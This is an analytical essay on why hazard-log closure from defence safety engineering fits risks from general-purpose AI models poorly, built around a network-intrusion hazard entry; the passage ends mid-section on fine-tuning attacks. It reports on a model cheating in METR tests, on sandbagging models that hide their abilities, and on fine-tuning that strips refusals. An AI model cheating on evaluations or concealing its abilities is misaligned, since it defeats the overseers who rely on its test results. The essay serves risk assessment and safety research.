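# Why risks from general-purpose AI models resist hazard closure

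## How safety engineering closes a hazard

Engineers use a hazard log to record how a system could harm people, property or the environment, what they have done about each risk, and who decided that they had done enough. Each risk has an entry with an assessment, controls, an owner and a status. An entry starts open and closes when nobody plans further action on it. This happens when the risk is gone, when the team has reduced it, verified the reduction and accepted the remaining risk, or when the risk turns out not to apply to the system.

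Engineers close hazards in fields such as defence, aviation and nuclear power. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have begun to borrow from these fields, but hazards are harder to close for their models. A hazard entry for such a model can look finished and still need a new assessment after someone outside the developer writes better software around the model, trains it further, or puts it to a use nobody had listed. The reasons are easiest to see by starting with a case where closure works.

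### Terms

The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness or damage. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. For example, a frayed cable is a hazard, the fire it starts is a mishap, and the risk combines how bad the fire would be with how likely it is. A control (the American term is "mitigation measure") removes the hazard or, failing that, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

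In *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of its online safety guidance (ASEMS), the UK Ministry of Defence describes a hazard log as a "continually updated record" of hazards, accident sequences and accidents. The ministry acknowledges that some people find the name misleading, because the log also holds the controls, the evaluations and the reasons for each decision.

The two countries differ on residual risk. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard, explains that the Americans dropped the term from this edition because department policy now requires somebody to accept a risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. The standard uses three other terms instead. Initial risk is the first assessment and serves as a fixed baseline. Target risk is the level that the programme manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk of a hazard in "a specified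 hardware/software configuration during an event", such as a trial, a demonstration or the fielding of the system. "Residual risk" suggests a remainder that a team works out once, but event risk must be worked out for each configuration and each occasion, so one system may need several acceptances over its life.

In Britain, a team may stop reducing a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP*, by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that this means weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a firm may decline a further measure only if the cost, minus whatever the measure saves the firm (for example, on replacing plant), is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The idea goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal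 judgment that HSE often cites, although SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that it decided a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case. HSE is now reviewing the ALARP guidelines that it gave its inspectors in 2001.

Finally, risk acceptance is the decision of a named authority to tolerate a risk without further mitigation. Greater risks require a more senior authority. Under the US policy that Gill describes, a programme manager accepts Low and Medium risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive accepts High ones. A representative of the users must formally concur before a Serious or High risk is accepted.

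### A sharp edge, from first entry to closure

Thacker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a talk from the same conference, advises that a good hazard description names an outcome, a mechanism and a source. In one of Thacker's examples, the outcome is a laceration, the mechanism is unprotected skin exposure and the source is a sharp edge. Suppose the edge runs along the access panel of a radar cabinet.

When an engineer notices a hazard in a design review, they open an entry for it in the hazard log. The entry names the system, subsystem and hardware version, the operating mode in which the hazard arises (for example, maintenance), its cause, and the person who has to act on it.

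Engineers then assess the hazard's severity and probability. A cut that makes a technician miss a day of work is Marginal, the third of four severity categories in MIL-STD-882E. The first, Catastrophic, starts at a death or a loss of $10 million. Technicians open this panel often, and several will cut a hand over the life of the cabinet, so the hazard is rated Probable, the second highest of six probability levels. A Marginal severity and a Probable rating together make the risk Serious.

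The Department of Defense ranks the options for dealing with a hazard from most to least effective: design the hazard out, change the design to make the mishap rarer or milder, add an engineered guard, add a warning device, and use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. It advises against relying on the last group alone for hazards that could kill or disable someone. Suppose the manufacturer could fold the edge back only by retooling the production line. The team instead fits a rubber strip along the edge and adds an instruction in the maintenance manual to wear gloves. A British team would then have to ask whether the cost of retooling is grossly out of proportion to the few cuts that would still happen despite the strip and gloves, in which case the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

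The entry does not close yet, because somebody still has to verify that every cabinet has its strip and that the strip works. The manual may also be late. Under the ministry's guidance, the log should show the hazard as open, and the ALARP argument should count as provisional, until the team has confirmed that all mitigation actions are complete. The ministry gives the example of an operating procedure that nobody will write until long after the hazard was identified. Military need may exceptionally justify declaring a risk ALARP with measures outstanding, under strict guidelines. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a companion to the procedure, gives sample values for the status field that follow the same sequence: just opened, awaiting confirmation of mitigation, ALARP.

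With both the strip and the manual in place, a cut is unlikely but possible, which the Americans call Remote, and the risk drops to Medium. The programme manager can accept a risk at that level by signing for it. The log records the manager's name, the date and the version of the cabinet the signature covers, and the entry closes.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure, engineers mark a hazard log entry as closed and attach the justification, but they don't delete the entry. The log is kept as a historical record after the project ends. It may also be used as evidence in court, which is one reason the ministry wants every change to be traceable to the person who made it.

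### Three grounds for closing

The cabinet entry closed because the team had controlled the risk and an authority had accepted the risk that remained. It could have closed in two other ways.

If the manufacturer had folded the edge back, the hazard would no longer have existed. MIL-STD-882E has a probability level for this, Eliminated, and no amount of doctrine, training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard to that level. Gloves, for example, make a cut less likely but leave the edge exposed.

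If the entry never applied, for example because the panel sits inside a sealed unit that no technician opens, the ministry would have the team mark the entry "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and write down why.

These grounds for closing a hazard depend to different degrees on what happens later. Removal depends least, since a folded edge stays folded whatever the technicians do. A controlled risk stays acceptable only while the strip stays in place and people read the manual. If a hazard was closed as out of scope and someone later decides to repair sealed units in the field, the reasoning for closing it no longer holds, but the log still shows it as closed.

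### Four assumptions behind a closed entry

A signature accepting a risk is therefore conditional, and the defence documents state the conditions fairly openly. Four of these conditions matter here.

The first is a fixed configuration. In Gill's summary, a risk acceptance is valid for a given system configuration, operating parameters and environment, so the signature for version 3 of the cabinet does not cover version 4. When a Department of Defense contract includes the optional hazard-tracking task, each entry and each mitigation in the tracking system must trace to specific hardware designs or software releases.

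Closure also assumes that the system has a limited range of uses. A log describes the system and its scope of use, and the engineers look for hazards within that scope. The cabinet's scope fits in one sentence: trained technicians service it at a base, with the power off.

The controls must then stay in place. The ministry requires a log report to separate existing controls from planned ones, and every control has an owner. The prime contractor owns a design change, the training authority owns a topic in a course, and the user owns a procedure.

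Finally, closing a hazard requires an owner who can still act after the system is fielded. Gill describes two courses for when a fielded system proves more dangerous than its assessors thought. The authority can accept the higher risk for a specified period, relying on signs, procedures and protective equipment until a fix goes out, or it can "ground the fleet". Commanders generally find the second course unacceptable because they need the equipment. It is still available to them, since somebody knows where the cabinets are and can order people to stop opening them.

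### The same log for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different kinds of task. Models are released in two main forms. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users can reach it only through them. An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. People can build on both kinds through fine-tuning and scaffolds. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its behaviour or abilities. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps and repeated attempts.

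The assumption of bounded use fails first, even without misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how established risk management fits frontier AI, its term for general-purpose systems, and finds difficulties at the first step, where the standards tell an organisation to state the intended use. For a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, an accurate statement would be close to "whatever people ask of it". Stating the intended use is also not enough, because the harms that worry people come largely from uses the developer did not intend, and these are hard to list. What the system can do depends on the context, the prompt, the tools connected to it and the downstream systems it interacts with. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios.

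The boundary of the system is at least as unclear as the boundary of its use. A standard for AI management may distinguish a system's producer from its provider and its customer, but a hospital supplier that fine-tunes another company's model is both a customer and a producer. Ziosi and colleagues find no standardised way to list who depends on whom in such a chain or who is responsible for which interface, and they expect blind spots where the parts connect.

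A developer could limit a model's use on paper by writing a narrow intended use into its terms of service. The third ground for closing a hazard would then be suspiciously easy to meet, because the developer could declare every misuse out of scope and close its entry in the log. The edge in the radar cabinet was out of scope because nobody could reach it, whereas the terms of service would only ask people not to misuse the model.

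Accepting a risk is also harder for AI developers than for older industries, which can state how much risk they accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They also cite the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger specified safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how often harm will follow or how much.

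Many developers also assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the developer's own last model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each release is acceptable because it adds little risk to the one before, developers can properly close every hazard entry while the total risk rises.

Software failure probabilities were hard to estimate even before AI. The Department of Defense tells its engineers that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. It has them assess instead how severe a mishap would be and how much control the software has, and test more thoroughly where severity or control is greater. With AI, the list of functions to assess has also become indefinitely long.

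### An entry about network intrusion

A developer might open this entry for such a model: *the model enables an unskilled person to carry out a multi-step network intrusion*. In Thacker's form, the outcome is the intrusion, the mechanism is an untrained person who hands the work to the model, and the source is the model's ability to do that work. Severity is fairly easy to assign, because a break-in that costs its victim $10 million is Catastrophic on the American scale. Probability is harder to assign, for the reasons above and one more.

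The American definition of a mishap covers unintentional harm, whereas an intrusion is deliberate. This entry belongs to both safety engineering and security engineering, which have historically made their arguments separately. Intent matters in practice because an intruder who meets one working control will try the next, while a hazard such as a sharp edge does not respond to the controls around it.

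The developer can use all three grounds for closing, at least in form. It might argue that the model cannot do the task, which is called an inability argument and comes closest to "not considered credible". It might argue that the model could do the task but that safeguards such as trained refusals, filters on the provider's servers and the power to suspend accounts hold the risk down. Or it might try to remove the ability altogether, the counterpart of folding back the edge. Whichever ground it picks, the entry rests on the same four assumptions as the cabinet's, and each of them can fail.

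| Assumption | Sharp edge on a cabinet | Network intrusion with a model | What can break it for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | One panel design | The version, settings and scaffold that the testers used | Better scaffolds and better elicitation (the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test); fine-tuning; a new model version |
| Bounded use | Maintenance by trained technicians | The uses and surroundings that the developer assessed | New uses, new connected tools, changed targets |
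| Controls that stay in place | Rubber strip, glove instruction | Refusals, server-side filters, account suspension | Fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals; release of the weights, which leaves the server-side controls behind |
| An owner who can still act | Contractor refits; commander grounds the fleet | Provider patches, restricts or withdraws a hosted model | Release of the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies |

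Two items in the table have no equivalent in the cabinet example. First, a better scaffold can invalidate the entry even if the model's parameters have not changed, because the configuration includes both the model and whatever surrounds it. Second, releasing the weights breaks two assumptions at once, because it removes the server-side controls and leaves nobody able to restore them.

### The objection that every log is live

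A closed hazard can be reopened. If the supplier of the rubber strip switches to a cheaper glue, for example, the cabinet entry may reopen. Under MIL-STD-882E, the programme office maintains the tracking system for the life of the equipment and watches for changes in interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions. If a known hazard proves worse than assessed, someone has to accept it again. The ministry wants regular reviews, and updates whenever an incident or new information arrives. A US Air Force rule for its Arnold test complex requires a review of High risks every year or whenever the system changes.

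Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of how AI developers use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the ministry's scheme, it draws mainly on the hazard log. AI researchers adopted safety cases because dangerous industries use them, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they kept the name and left out much of the method. An aviation safety case runs from the first design decisions to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases concentrate on deployment and argue, in effect, that the model is safe to release because the developer has looked for problems and found none. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, which tests then confirm; the absence of crashes in testing would not be enough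 to show that it is safe.

Feakins and colleagues give an example relevant to the intrusion entry. They found that a published template for a cyber inability argument puts test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Closing the hazard requires that argument, because a test result shows only what a model did in one configuration, and the claim also covers what it will do when strangers use it.

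On this view the remedy is better practice, and Feakins and colleagues think much of the older method transfers. They sketch how a developer might handle the residual risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contain relevant material and are too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to behave acceptably, finds that imperfect, and adds further safety training. The risk owner then decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter the user. The sketch is sensible, but it leaves out the hard part, which is showing that the remaining risk is low enough and will stay so.

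Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on ALARP. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity term would look infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. It is hard to see how, because ALARP lets a developer stop when further effort is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and no effort is grossly disproportionate to reducing the risk of an infinite harm. This problem does not arise for the intrusion entry because its harm, though large, is finite.

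The objection is right that the older industries reopen hazard entries, and that developers who treat release as the end of the analysis have misread the method they borrowed. But it doesn't address how often the assumptions fail or who can make them fail.

When someone proposes a new panel for the cabinet, the proposal goes through configuration control, and the Department of Defense requires procedures that bring the change to the attention of the people who manage risk. The log can stay current because the people who keep it, or people who report to them, handle the changes. An outsider who builds a better scaffold for an AI model, or fine-tunes a downloaded model in a rented data centre, files no change proposal. Some of these outsiders also want the outcome that the log entry describes. Through-life safety management presupposes a party that can follow the system through its life. The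 provider of a hosted model can partly fill this role, but an open-weight model may have no such party.

The difference between AI models and other products is one of degree. Car owners fit parts the manufacturer never tested, and doctors prescribe medicines for conditions the label does not mention. But a car owner alters one car, whereas someone who modifies an AI model can post it online for anyone to copy.

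### Public evidence on how often AI entries close

If the difference is one of degree, measuring it would be useful, but little public data is available. Feakins and colleagues judge AI developers well placed to start hazard logging, and point to capability tests, blog posts on safety concerns, and system cards, in which developers describe a model's risks and safeguards at release. Their examples do not include a developer's log that records the status of each entry, and they give no rate of closure or reopening. Ziosi and colleagues describe what a risk register, their term for such a log, should contain, including its assumptions and its changes between versions, but this description includes no figures on closure or reopening.

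Such logs may still exist, since a developer may well keep one internally. But a claim like "most AI entries reopen within a year" would have no evidence behind it. Nor would a comparison with older industries, because the American standard and the British guidance explain how to treat an entry but don't report how many reopen. The case that AI entries resist closure therefore has to rest on mechanisms and documented instances, which can show that a given kind of entry reopens and how, but not what share of such entries do.

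System cards might one day serve as hazard logs for AI models. At present, a card is closest to what the ministry calls a Hazard Log Report, a snapshot of the log on a given date. If developers carried the same entries from one card to the next and gave each a status, successive cards would show entries closing and reopening.

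## Gains from better tools and testing after release

An inability argument for closing the network-intrusion entry relies on tests of the model with a particular scaffold, set of prompts and time limit for each attempt. After release, people can improve the scaffold and prompts and extend the time limit without changing the model's weights.

### How unchanged weights can do more

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training. Some give the model a tool, such as a calculator or a web browser. Some change the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step, so that it writes out intermediate results before it answers. Some improve the scaffold, the software around the model, for example by splitting a long job into smaller ones or passing error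 messages back to the model. Others have the model produce many candidate answers and then pick one. The review also includes fine-tuning on better data, which does change the model's weights but typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

Giving a model more attempts at a task raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, unless it has no chance of solving the task. If it has a 5% chance each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is often easy in cyber tasks because an intruder can see whether the break-in worked, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025).

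Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker with little computing power and no outside help could improve an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps. They started with an open-weight coding model, a published scaffold and exercises from a security competition for high-school students, and limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end chip. They tried giving the agent more attempts, making each attempt longer, having the model revise its own prompts and workflows, and training the model on its own successful solutions. The agent's score rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Returns diminished as they added attempts and lengthened them. Repeated attempts may also help less against a live target, because an account may lock after several failed logins.

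### New abilities and missed ones

Some of these gains are new abilities of the whole system. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that combined several copies of the model GPT-4 with a laboratory robot to plan and run chemical experiments. A language model with no equipment cannot run experiments, so even thorough testing of the model alone would not reveal this ability.

In other cases the model already had the ability, but testing failed to reveal it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an example in *More compute, more capability* (2026). One of its exercises is a simulated network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to work through. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers cap them to limit how much computing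 a model uses. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for models that could finish with a larger budget.

An entry in the hazard log may be reopened because the system has changed or because the original test stopped too early. If somebody connects a robot to a model, the earlier decision may still have been right for the system it covered. If the test stopped too early, the decision was wrong when it was signed, and every other entry that relied on the same kind of test is suspect too. The two cases overlap, because a token budget is also part of the configuration. A workable rule is to count an ability as missed if the testers could have found it at the time with tools that already existed.

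### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a given score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′/C*.

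The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. They use cases where a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it, so the ratio of the computing used to train the two models gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain was more than 20x. Toolformer also had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement in translation, a gain of about 1x.

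Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5x, and some were above 20x. A few estimates were far higher, including one of over 3,900x for training a model to follow instructions. That test measured the same human preferences that the training had aimed at, and many other tests showed no gain. Researchers may also report the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and a large gain can mean only that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. The unit often doesn't work for agents, since a model without a scaffold may be unable to attempt the task at all. The figures come from the models of 2020 to 2023 and shouldn't be read as current values, but the unit is still useful for thinking about margins.

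### A margin of six

Suppose a developer estimates that its model would need six times the training compute to reach the level at which the intrusion risk becomes unacceptable, and closes the entry with a 6x safety margin. A year later, one outside group publishes a scaffold that improves performance on intrusion tasks as much as a 5x increase in training compute would, and another publishes a prompting method equivalent to a 2x increase. Either gain alone fits within the margin, but nobody has measured how they combine. If they multiply, the total is 10x, which exceeds the margin. If they overlap completely, perhaps because both help the model detect its own mistakes, the total is 5x and the entry can stay closed.

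Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains fall well below the product of the individual gains, but they found too few studies to check. Their estimates for Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, suggest that how well gains combine varies with the task. Fine-tuning alone gave a gain of about 5x on both a school mathematics test and a science test. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the combined gain was 6x in mathematics and 12x in science. A margin of six would just cover the gain in mathematics, but the gain in science would be twice that margin. These are rough estimates from a simple fitted curve, and neither test involves breaking into networks.

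### Larger budgets in cyber tests

Until recently, giving a model more time in a cyber test seldom changed the result, because models lost track of the task. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

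AISI later measured the effect in terms of task length. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones do, so the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year of releases is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A developer that tests successive models with the same token limit will therefore tend to underestimate the capabilities of its newest model most.

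The effect depends heavily on the subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
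| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, and the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain. The cyber result is clearer, since all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string.

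A model that fails a task after running out of budget would not necessarily succeed with a larger one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security challenges. Substantially larger budgets made almost no difference, and the model may have been wasting its tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on both attack and defence. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, though unevenly, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark, where agents often ran more searches after they had already missed the important clue. One comparison can't establish that larger budgets favour attackers, but it gives developers no reason to assume that defenders will gain as much as attackers.

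### One model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest recent measurement of what a scaffold contributes comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results for one model in two harnesses, the organisation's word for the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for the model, which keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

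| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

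Letting the model keep its reasoning raised its score to almost 100%, at lower cost. A tester who had only the Standard harness would have seen scores of 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% when turning the effort up from high to maximum, and could easily have concluded from the shrinking gains that the model was close to its limit.

Both scores date from the same day, so it would be a mistake to read the gap as progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, made that mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already shown in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the earlier model did far better with retained reasoning and condensed histories.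 Outsiders may be able to get similar gains. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official 30.16%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. A hazard log covers what somebody could get the model to do, so the higher score is the relevant one there. Neither score measures a hazard. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a 37-point gain on them does not predict the gain on an intrusion test. But the difference between the scores does show that a low score in one scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

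### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can also depend on how the testers count misconduct. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

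METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

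Suppose the intrusion entry could close if the model's horizon was below 24 hours. It would close under METR's standard scoring and stay open under the other two scoring rules. Even the standard estimate has an interval that runs to 40 hours, so the true horizon could be above the threshold. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest software work. But an intrusion entry concerns a model's ability to get past barriers that someone has put in its way, and some of the conduct METR marked as failure is evidence of that ability.

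The three figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is dangerous. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. A developer could still act on such an assessment, as long as the log records that its conclusions depended little on the horizon.

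### Models that perform below their ability

A model can score low even when testers give it ample time and a good scaffold, because it conceals its abilities, which is usually called sandbagging. Deliberate sandbagging is more alarming, but developers may also cause sandbagging by accident. They might try to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only suppresses it, or train a model to stop refusing and leave it giving poor answers instead.

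In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether one team of researchers could detect sandbagging in models prepared by another. Some of the five models performed badly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity, the testing team classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

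Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch a deceptive model, but less so for the owner of a log entry, who mainly needs to know how well the model can perform.

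In the same study, however, training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging failed to restore their performance on the tasks where they were, so testers need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, had found that a few good demonstrations often suffice, but warned that the method may fail where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human who could demonstrate it. Testers can hire a professional to demonstrate a known type of intrusion, but not an attack that no one has thought of. Models that researchers lock with a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being trained to.

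Newer results differ on how reliable fine-tuning is. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) treats it as the standard and reports that another technique matches it on eleven password-locked models. But in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two locked models reached only 28% and 18% accuracy after full fine-tuning and 39% and 21% after a lighter form, compared with 58% and 51% when the prompt included five solved examples. A tester who used only fine-tuning would have missed much of what those models could do, so it is safer to try several methods and record the highest result.

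### Whether thorough testing and a margin are enough

A developer could address much of this by testing with the best scaffolds, large budgets and fine-tuning, and by leaving a margin for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues recommended this in 2023 and gave as an example a policy Anthropic published that year. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a safety margin.

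This works well where extra effort no longer improves results. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget, so an entry that depended on that kind of question-answering might close with a modest margin. A forward-looking judgement has also held in one case. METR had judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* later described a successor as a low-risk incremental improvement, although METR reached that conclusion only after evaluating the model.

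The intrusion entry is harder to close this way because the cyber results are still rising at the largest budgets in AISI's published curves. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. That would be better than an arbitrary limit, but it would not have helped with ARC-AGI-3, where scores in one harness were levelling off while a different harness could add 37 points. Testers can show that they have exhausted the methods they tried, but the margin also has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. To cover the larger gains in Davidson and colleagues' review, it would have to exceed 20x even if no two of them combined, and a developer of leading models would seldom have a margin that large.

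Falling prices can also use up a margin. The intrusion entry concerns an unskilled person, so part of the case for closing it may be that such a person could not afford enough attempts. That argument is already doubtful for many tasks at $10 an attempt. As the cost per token falls, such a person can afford more of the expensive results, even without any technical advance.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a smaller margin if it monitored how people used the model and restricted dangerous uses as they appeared. A developer can do this only with a hosted model, so the same test results can justify closing the entry for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one.

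## Fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

Suppose the developer can't show that its model is unable to carry out a network intrusion, and closes the hazard entry because of its controls instead. The main control is that the model has been trained to refuse when a user asks for help with a break-in. This refusal comes from further training, so it sits in the same weights as the model's abilities. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore remove it, sometimes without noticing.

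### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuning set consists of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as choosing a change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example *i*, sᵢ is the set of standing instructions placed before it, and aᵢ is the target answer. Nothing in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse other requests, so this training does nothing to prevent a change to the weights that makes the target answers more likely but also weakens refusals.

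A model usually keeps its abilities when fine-tuning removes its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If a refusal is such a wrapper, a little more training can remove it and leave the underlying knowledge intact. Qi and colleagues found that models that had lost their refusals still performed well on ordinary tasks, and slightly better on a few.

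Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons, without deciding between them. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or the helpful answers in the data may teach it to do what the user asks, making it less likely to refuse.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

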